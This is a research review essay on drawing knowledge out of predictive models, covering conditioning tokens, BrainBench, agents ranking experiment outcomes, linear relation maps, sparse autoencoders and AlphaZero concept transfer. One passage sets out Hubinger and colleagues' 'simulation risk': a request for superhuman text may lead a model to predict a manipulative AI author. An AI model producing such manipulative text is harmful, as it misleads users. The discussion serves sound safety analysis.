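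In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used similar labels in the first stage of training. They scored each sentence or line automatically, then put a "good" token in front of those that passed a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest. To generate text, they started with the "good" token. Of the five training methods they compared, this gave the best combination of desirable text and general ability.

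The scorers checked for offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains in more detail. They did not measure whether text was true. The abstract of the 2023 paper lists falsehoods among the faults of internet text, but scoring text for falsehoods requires a way to tell which sentences are false. The quality scores that developers have since tried in pretraining have the same limitation. For code, developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of signal more directly by rewarding a model when its program passes tests.

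### Telling a model that it is an expert

The simplest way to ask for better text is to include a sentence such as "You are an expert physicist" in the prompt. This requires no additional training, but the sentence has no consistent meaning in the training data, because experts seldom introduce themselves as experts and many people who claim expertise lack it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas did about as much harm as good when applied to every question. They generally worked better than random personas, but a model trained to reason step by step did worse with an expert persona than with a random one. The paper's explanation is that such models benefit from a longer prompt, which strengthens their reasoning, rather than from the expertise.

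That result counts against the idea that a model gives its best answers only when prompted to be an expert. It is less surprising for assistants whose post-training has already made a knowledgeable character the default. But the Professor Smith prompt also did little for GPT-3, which was a base model. Markers meant to lower skill may work badly in language models too. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that a model playing a novice can keep reasoning like an expert.

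### Asking for an outcome nobody achieved

Asking for a high rating or a correct solution is close to a technique called return-conditioned supervised learning. Developers record what an agent did and what total reward, or return, it got. They train a network to predict the actions from the situation and the return, then ask it for the actions that go with a high return. When this works is the question that *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) takes up in its title. Two limits follow directly from Bayes' rule, which *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to the method. In simplified notation, for an action a, a situation x and a return R,

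P(a | x, R) = P(a | x) · P(R | x, a) / P(R | x)

The network starts from how often people took each action and gives more weight to actions that tended to be followed by the requested return. If nobody in the data got that return, P(R | x) is zero and the formula is undefined. A trained network will still output something, but the data don't determine what. The same problem arises when a user asks Maia-3 for a rating of 4,000, or asks a text predictor for an insight beyond any in its training data.

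The other limit is that a high return can come from luck rather than a good choice. Suppose one action always earns 60 points, while a gamble earns 100 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, and the people in the data choose each half the time. The probability of a return of 100 is 0.1 after the gamble and 0.05 overall, so the formula gives the gamble a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. A network asked for 100 points therefore gambles every time and earns 10 on average, although the other action would earn 60.

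Some celebrated scientific papers were gambles of this kind, bold guesses on thin evidence that turned out to be right. People forget the similar guesses that turned out wrong. A marker for celebrated papers would therefore train a network to make bold guesses, most of which would be wrong.

### What fifty marked articles have in common

Besides their formal style and handful of journals, Byrnes's 50 articles might share a field, and many would be decades old, because reputations take time. Training a network to predict the text rewards learning all of these features. If one article in 50 is about genetics and all the marked ones are, associating the token with genetics lowers the loss by up to ln 50, or about 3.9, on each marked article. The network can recognize genetics from a few vocabulary words, but it has to follow the argument to recognize insight.

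Marking more articles of the same kind doesn't help, because the best prediction uses everything the marked articles share. The marker will tend to mean "an insightful genetics article from a famous journal of the 1970s". A user who puts it before a question about a new drug may get the style and outdated beliefs of that period, which could make the answer less accurate than it would be with no marker.

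A better approach is to pair each marked article with less insightful, unmarked ones from the same journal, year and topic, so that field, style and period don't predict the token. AlphaCode's training data had this property. It contained an average of 493 solutions per problem in C++ alone, and 27% of those were correct. Because the right and wrong solutions address the same problem, a network can't treat "correct" as a label for the topic.

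For science, people would have to find the pairs and judge which article is better, so human judgment would again set the limit. The pairs could include papers that experts rejected at the time but later evidence confirmed, so that the token doesn't just mark what experts accept. But every example would still concern a question that people have since settled, and the chess results don't show whether the network would generalize to unsettled ones. Tests on scientific findings that a model can't have read would address this more directly.

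### When the likeliest author is an AI

If a network does generalize from a request for extraordinary text, it may infer who could have written such text. A chess record with both players rated 3,500 almost certainly comes from two engines, so a good predictor of chess records would continue it as an engine would. This inference is harmless in chess, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about it when the predicted author is a powerful AI with aims of its own.

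Suppose a model predicts that 1% of future biology papers will have an AI author. If human and AI papers are equally likely to be competent, a prompt for a competent paper leaves the probability of an AI author at 1%. But if the prompt describes a breakthrough that would appear in one in a million human papers and one in a thousand AI papers, the odds of an AI author rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. A user who asks for superhuman quality will therefore probably get the model's prediction of an AI-written paper, even if the prompt never mentions AI.

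The text would then be a prediction of what that AI would write. If the model predicts that the AI would be manipulative, its most accurate prediction is a manipulative paper, even if the model itself has no bad intentions. The danger depends on a model that predicts far better than those in the experiments here, and on what it predicts about future AI. But the inference itself requires no unusual assumptions, and web text now contains plenty of AI writing for a model to learn from.

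According to Hubinger and colleagues, a user who wants more from a predictive model has to condition on something less likely, which adds "simulation risk", roughly the risk that the predicted text comes from a malign AI. They note that conditioning on a good outcome can still work much better than just hoping for one, provided the model assigns a probability well under 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing.

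One response is to ask for a less ambitious text, such as a paper that a good human team could have written with a few more years of work. Another is to make an AI author implausible, by dating the document to a time before AI could have written it or by describing a world where AI research had stopped. Like Byrnes's premise of a world without AGI, this works only if the model conditions on the stated date or world. Also, an author in 2015 can't use anything discovered since, and imitating a human author of any date brings back the human errors that the marker was supposed to remove.

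## Predicting findings that no text states

Byrnes suggested describing an experiment that nobody has done and letting the model fill in the result. Researchers in neuroscience, chemistry, social science and AI have tried versions of this.

In the easiest of these tests, the model ranks outcomes that someone else has already written down, and most of the evidence comes from tests of this kind. Producing the result unaided is harder, because the model has to find it among everything that could have happened. Explaining why the result holds is a separate ability, since a model can predict a result correctly for a bad reason.

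### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. Neuroscientists changed the results in 200 abstracts, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, and kept the background and methods the same. GPT-4 altered another 100. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

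This test is Byrnes's blank with two possible answers. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on both versions, without having it write anything. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Suppose the versions differ in one word out of 300, and the model gives the true word a probability of 60% and the altered one 40%. If nothing else changes, the two perplexities differ by only 0.14%, but the model gets full credit.

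Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Base models did better than their chat versions. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation hinders scientific inference. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts documents, and chat training may disturb that ability without removing any knowledge of neuroscience.

### Whether the models had seen the results

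A model trained on the original abstracts would predict them more easily, so Luo and colleagues ran several checks for memorization. One divides a text's compressed size under zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, by its perplexity. A high ratio suggests memorization, because the text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict. The Gettysburg Address had a high ratio and BrainBench did not. This is weak evidence that the models had not seen the abstracts, because where the training data were known, the ratios for articles inside and outside them overlapped heavily. The check probably misses an article that appeared only once in the training data.

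Dates are better evidence. The training data for the Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon models ended in 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts, though preprints of some articles could have appeared earlier. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones.

The cleanest check used new base models. Luo and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on neuroscience literature from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items:

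| Test-taker | Accuracy | Training data end before 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 63.4% | |
| Experts in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item | 66.2% | |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained from scratch | 63% | Yes |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, trained from scratch | 72% | Yes |
| Average of 15 models with 7 to 180 billion parameters | 81.4% | Yes for most, unknown for Mistral |

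The most reliable comparison is therefore 72% against 63.4%. With 200 items, the standard error on the 72% is about three points, so the lead is probably not due to chance. The larger models' further gain may come from their size, their broader training data or a few leaked preprints.

### What else could explain the scores

Scientists write abstracts after they know the results, so the background section tends to lead up to the finding, and the choice of what to mention can reveal it. This makes picking the real abstract easier than forecasting a result from a plan written before the experiment. The human experts had the same clues, but the researchers excluded people who admitted to using outside resources, so the experts were working from memory. Probably few of the abstracts were in any expert's exact specialty.

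A model might also detect that the text has been edited. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that contained the altered results, accuracy fell sharply. This counts against clumsy wording as the whole explanation, since clumsy wording would still be visible in a single sentence. It doesn't rule out inconsistencies between an edited result and the rest of the abstract, which GPT-4 was told at length to avoid. A follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used the abstracts that GPT-4 had altered because the models' lead over people was smaller on them, though still clear. The smaller lead could mean that people's edits are easier for a model to spot, but GPT-4's changes may simply have been easier for people.

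*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text with its order reversed also do very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A perfect predictor would give the same answer in either direction, because the probability of a text is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities of its words from the front or from the back. The result shows that a model can score highly without following the argument from method to finding as a person would.

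BrainBench also provides little evidence about context markers. Every abstract came after a sentence telling the model that it was a neuroscientist with deep knowledge of the field, and the main results don't include a comparison without that sentence.

### Current models and unpublished experiments

In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the setup of a laboratory experiment instead of a finished abstract. The agents also received a list of candidates, such as 13 chemical reactions that differ only in one additive, and had to rank them by measured outcome. They used twelve current post-trained models and had up to eight hours to search the web, write code and run simulations. The scores therefore reflect what an agent can find or calculate as well as what its model learned in training.

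The score is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, for n candidates,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the predicted and measured rank of candidate i. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones average 0. Swapping the top two of four candidates gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average, 0.478, on 100 tasks from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, but its provider's safety filter blocked it on 56 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at medium effort. Across all scored runs, the typical ranking put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far below the 81.4% on BrainBench, but the two tests cover different fields, and Tu and colleagues deliberately left out easy trends. They also chose tasks partly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs, so the absolute scores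 mean little.

Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments on antibodies, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. No model can have read these results, and no model's scores influenced which experiments were included. Among the eleven setups that completed at least nine of the tasks, average scores ranged from 0.206 to 0.405, and twelve of the thirteen setups beat random rankings. This is the best evidence so far that language models can predict findings no text states.

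All thirteen setups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but only between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they tolerate. One explanation is that the literature contains good rules of thumb for conductivity but not for the voltage range as the laboratory measured it.

GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at maximum effort than at medium effort, although it took a median of 4.8 times as long. On the public tasks, the agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions that an outcome rises or falls steadily with some property. Pooling the agents' rankings would therefore leave much of the error.

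### Predicting people

In social science, a model's imitation of people can help predict findings rather than get in the way. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, a post-trained model, answer as participants with specified profiles would, then compared its answers across experimental conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff.

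Ashokkumar and colleagues avoided a common mistake by checking the treatment effects directly. A simulated population can give realistic answers overall and still react wrongly to an experimental treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title.

But correlation ignores scale, so a model that doubles every effect can still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4 did overestimate the effects, roughly twofold according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. The report adds that human forecasters also overestimate effects. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

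Older models may lack this ability altogether. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, the experts' 0.87, and GPT-3.5's only 0.07.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers that a model could easily have read, so this result is much weaker evidence of forecasting.

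### Predicting AI research

How well a model predicts such findings depends heavily on how it gets its knowledge. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The post-trained models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. The paper takes this to show that it is important to elicit the ability properly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that small models trained on such comparisons matched or beat frontier models, though only for language-processing benchmarks.

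Training on past comparisons may bring out something the model had already inferred, or it may add new knowledge, and a higher score is consistent with either. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which used more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models, suggests that the knowledge is new. Giving the predictors lessons from real experiments raised their rank correlation on untried changes in the same setting by 0.27, and could help more than switching to another model or increasing reasoning effort. If the pretrained networks had already contained those lessons in usable form, supplying them should have made less difference.

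### Facts scattered across training documents

None of these tests shows whether the model inferred the fact or only found one wording more likely than another. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. No training document identified the unnamed city, but distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate it. The model could afterwards say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning.

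Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could likewise say whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could define the function f and calculate its inverse. The training rewards none of these statements. A network can minimize its loss on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time by giving heads a probability of 70%, without connecting that number with the word "biased".

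Of the results covered here, this is the closest to what Byrnes wanted to extract, a fact that the model inferred from its data and that no document states. Ordinary questions were enough to extract it. But Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures. The training data also made the task artificially easy, because many documents bore on the same hidden fact. In ordinary web text, clues to an undiscovered fact would be rare, noisy and mixed with everything else. Abreu and colleagues' model struggled to combine even two facts from different experts in a single step.

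### From ranking to producing and explaining

A model that ranks well is useful to a scientist who already has a list of candidates, but the task is much harder without a list. If a model ranked the true result above any single false one 81% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would rank the true result above ten false ones only about 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰). Real errors are not independent, so a real model would probably do better, but an open question has far more than ten possible results.

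A language model can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still get its size badly wrong. *Automated Social Science* (2024) ran new experiments with language models playing the participants, so no text contained the results, and then asked a language model to predict the results. Its estimates of the effects were on average 13.2 times too large. Simulating the participants one at a time gave very different results from asking for the outcome directly, which is a reason to prefer simulation where it is possible. This kind of simulation is not possible for questions about an electrolyte or a brain region, because they involve no participants whose responses a model could simulate.

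There is even less evidence about whether models can explain the findings they predict. BrainBench didn't require explanations, and Luo and colleagues expect human experts to go on supplying them. The agents in *Science Prediction Universe* had to submit a report with each ranking, but the grader scored only the ranking. When Tu and colleagues read selected runs, they found that the agents behind poor rankings had often calculated a convenient quantity that didn't determine the outcome. The models that defined f did describe the rule behind their data, but the researchers had chosen the function, so there was nothing to explain beyond the rule. An enzyme variant works better than its neighbours because of causes that the measurements don't contain, and a model could rank the variants correctly without representing any of those causes.

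## Concepts and relations read directly from a network

Context markers and experiments in prediction all use a model's output. The separate interface Byrnes imagined would instead connect directly to the concepts inside the model, which he pictured as discrete entries with transformations between them. Researchers have since looked for both the entries and the transformations inside Transformers. The clearest evidence of transformations comes from simple facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

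### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, mostly studied GPT-J, an open base model. When GPT-J reads the word "France" in a prompt about capitals, a middle layer computes a list of 4,096 numbers, s, at the last token of the name. At the end of the prompt, the last layer computes another such list, o, which determines the next word. Many complicated steps lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a single simple formula could replace them:

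o ≈ βWs + b

W is a grid of numbers and b is a list. Each relation has its own W and b, and the same W and b have to work for every country. The constant β is the same for every relation.

To find W, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in each number in s would change each number in o, for each of eight subjects. These rates of change form a grid called the Jacobian, and W is the average of the eight Jacobians. For each subject, they also subtracted the Jacobian times s from o, and b is the average of the results. This is the tangent-line approximation from calculus, extended to thousands of dimensions. It underestimated how much o changes, so they added a factor β to scale the change up.

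The method trains nothing, so unlike a probe it can't supply the answers itself. W comes entirely from the network's own computation.

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts about famous people and places, grammar, common sense and stereotypes. They scored each map by its faithfulness, or how often it gives the same first token as the full model for new subjects. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than half of the subjects.

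The linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly, so the model may use several layers to find them.

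A map could match the model's answers without describing how the model gets them, so the researchers also ran the maps backwards. For example, GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. The researchers used the inverse of W to calculate what change to the activations for "Miles Davis" should produce "guitar", made that change, and checked whether the model's answer changed. For almost every relation, these edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers. GPT-J therefore seems to use something close to these maps for part of its factual recall.

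### What the maps pick out

The maps resemble Byrnes's transformations but may not correspond to separate relations. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps gave the right answer for another relation more than 70% of the time. A map that takes a capital city to its country, for example, does much the same as one that takes a dish to its country. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country", rather than distinct relations.

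This also explains why the maps are easy to compress. Stored separately, 47 of them take up about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with fewer than a million numbers that gave more correct answers on the same facts. It did less well on subjects it hadn't seen. Across a larger set of 79 relations, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

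A second difficulty is that the maps work best for facts that are easy to get anyway. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same wide spread on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital matched the model 87.5% of the time, and the one for a person's father 7.5%. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers chose the best settings using the same subjects they scored.

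They then built a similar readout from the prompt "{} is known for", which contains a name in the blank but no relation. They checked how highly this readout ranked the answer the model would give when asked about a relation such as the capital. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the maps at 0.74. A fact seems easy to read out if it is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. When the model wrote freely about each subject, its text included a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

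This is discouraging for elicitation, because the facts that most need a special interface are the ones the model would not produce on its own. Rohweder and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the maps are more faithful when the subject and the answer often appear together in the training data, which is never the case for an undiscovered fact.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they seem, because the tests count only the first token of an answer. When OLMo was asked where 91 people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them, so a map that always output "University" would match it 59% of the time.

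Trained probes can extract more. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict the output direction of the answer from the subject's activations. The predictions were most accurate about three quarters of the way through each of the three models. But training the probe requires examples with known answers.

Both methods fall far short of a full query interface. A user needs a separate map for each relation, and finding it requires a prompt that already gets the model to use that relation. A user also can't work out what follows from a fact by applying one map after another, because the first map outputs last-layer activations for predicting a word, while the second takes middle-layer activations for a subject.

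### Right answers behind wrong outputs

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to look for knowledge that the model's output contradicts. Their tool, the attribute lens, applies a relation's map to activations from any prompt and shows which answers rank highest.

They wrote 11,891 prompts that tempt GPT-J to repeat a falsehood. A typical one states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then leaves the third statement unfinished. A second set states the falsehood once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J almost always completes these prompts with the falsehood. The researchers applied the lens to the activations at the last mention of the subject, here "England":

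| Prompt and method | Right answer ranked first | Right answer in the top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsehood stated twice, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Falsehood stated twice, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat, model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

This is direct evidence that a model can write one answer while its activations contain another. It supports the idea of a query interface, since the lens extracts a true answer from the same run that produces a false one.

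But Hernandez and colleagues chose only facts that GPT-J gets right without the misleading text, so a user who deleted that text would get the right answer every time, compared with 54% or 63% for the lens. The lens is more useful when nobody knows which part of the prompt is misleading.

The lens also offers little protection against popular misconceptions. It can undo the effect of a misleading prompt, but not of misleading training data, because the map approximates the model's answer to an ordinary question about the relation. If that answer is a misconception, even a perfectly faithful map returns it.

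### Features from sparse autoencoders

The linear maps start from a subject and a relation that a person has chosen. Sparse autoencoders instead look for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that approximates each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every input. The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, called features, measure how strongly each direction is present in this input. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping nearly all the features at zero. One common version allows only k of them to be active at a time. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has about 65,000 directions with k = 20. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

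A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages closely resembles an entry in Byrnes's imagined store. But to be useful, such a store should contain most of what the model has learned, and its entries should reflect concepts in the model rather than artifacts of the tool used to find them.

Dictionaries are incomplete even for simple facts. In 2024, Anthropic studied its model Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the boroughs of London. The researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. The dictionary's approximation also leaves an error, and a rare concept can be lost in it without raising the average error much. Missing rare concepts would be a serious weakness in a tool for finding knowledge that people don't have.

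More recently, researchers have tested the stability of features by training two autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting values, and checking how many features appear in both. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability depends heavily on k. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, about 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256.

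One possible reason is that both autoencoders find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Suppose the activations for some topic vary within a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 45° and 135°. Either pair can reproduce every point in the plane. But the closest match between their features has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, where 1 means the same direction, so a stability test would probably count them as different. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines whether this happens when a feature fails to reappear, and its title indicates that it does.

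If so, the network has stable structure, but the boundaries between individual "concepts" depend partly on the autoencoder. The same paper cites evidence that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for features of a random network, so a sensible label is weak evidence that a feature is a real unit of the model's knowledge.

*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to training that makes dictionaries with different starting values considerably more similar on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can also identify many of the unstable features without training a second autoencoder. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. These results make sparse autoencoders more reliable instruments, but they don't show that a network stores its knowledge as a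 list of separate concepts.

### Whether a good predictor has a coherent model of the world

Even a complete list of concepts would be of limited use if the network didn't combine them consistently. Board games are a simple test of this, because the true state of the world is the position on the board.

Othello-GPT is the best-known evidence that prediction can produce a coherent world model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but its predicted moves were almost always legal, and a probe could read the contents of each square from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This result is the strongest part of the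 evidence because it shows that the network uses the information the probe reads.

In 2024, however, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan had learned to continue routes without learning a consistent map. It nearly always predicted a legal next turn, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, they found streets that don't exist and could not physically connect. The network also performed poorly when they forced it to take detours.

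In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a network can use its world model for a question other than predicting the next item, which is close to what a query interface needs. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

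They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits by means of this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn to report the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

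After the network was trained on more data, a program searched for a formula to fit its predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

The comparison of masses is somewhat unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the Transformer may have had little chance to infer it from the positions. But that doesn't explain why the formulas were wrong about distance.

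Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few labelled games, and examined the labels the networks gave to other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that uses the board should give those sequences the same label. Across many random labellings, it should also tend to give different boards different labels. The Transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones, while an untrained Transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board in a new task.

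The networks often seem to recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one network to output the whole board, it made mistakes, but the legal moves on its incorrect boards often matched those on the real ones. This happens because two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction for the current move, so the loss at that point doesn't reward telling them apart.

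These results are compatible with the Othello-GPT findings. A probe tests whether information about the board is present in the activations, while fine-tuning tests whether the network readily uses it for something new. A separate interface could in principle read information that the network doesn't use, but it can't recover a general law if the network predicts orbits using only many local shortcuts.

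The networks here were also much smaller and more specialized than a large language model. Treutlein and colleagues' language models could define a hidden function after training only on its inputs and outputs, perhaps because they had learned from text what functions are and how people describe them. The sensible default is therefore to check whether a network has a coherent world model in each domain rather than infer one from accurate predictions.

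### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

All these tests look for something people already know, such as a capital city or Newton's law. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract knowledge that people don't have. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero plays much better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

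The researchers first collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, so these positions probably involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

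minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line

z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero. The resulting v represents something the preferred line has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

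Most of these directions were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns of activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

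Four grandmasters, all past or present holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the concepts. Each one solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
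| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, because the results ranged from gains on 8 concepts to losses on 2. Even with that larger error, the gain is probably not due to chance.

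One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough that White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later for long-term pressure. If the pawn has not advanced, the same sacrifice loses. Grandmasters know each of these ideas separately, but combining them goes against their usual principles. The grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

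The experiment had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, and that the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Their AI students learned more from the selected positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster tried random ones. So the study shows that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero, but not how much of that learning depended on finding the concepts in its activations.

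AlphaZero also differs from a text predictor in that it learned by playing against itself for the reward of winning, and never saw a human game or a chess book. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can read many standard human chess concepts from its activations. Its training never rewarded it for imitating a weak player's mistakes, so it already used its knowledge to play its best move. The researchers had to find the pattern behind many such moves.

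The method used on AlphaZero relied on its search, which ranks lines of play by how likely they are to win. The researchers used those rankings to decide which activations to compare. Applied to a text predictor, the same method could find a direction that represents what authors tend to say rather than what is true.

### Models of proteins and DNA

Biology offers a test closer to the original proposal, because many of its models learn by self-supervised prediction, such as filling in missing amino acids in proteins or predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. Evolution produced these sequences, so they don't reflect any author's mistaken beliefs. They record what survived, which is not quite the same as what works best or why.

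In *InterPLM* (2025), Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model. Many of the features matched known binding sites and structural patterns. Some were also active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, suggesting that the entries were incomplete. Simon and Zou compared the features with existing databases and ran no new laboratory experiments. The matches with known sites show that the method works, and biologists can test the possible missing labels.

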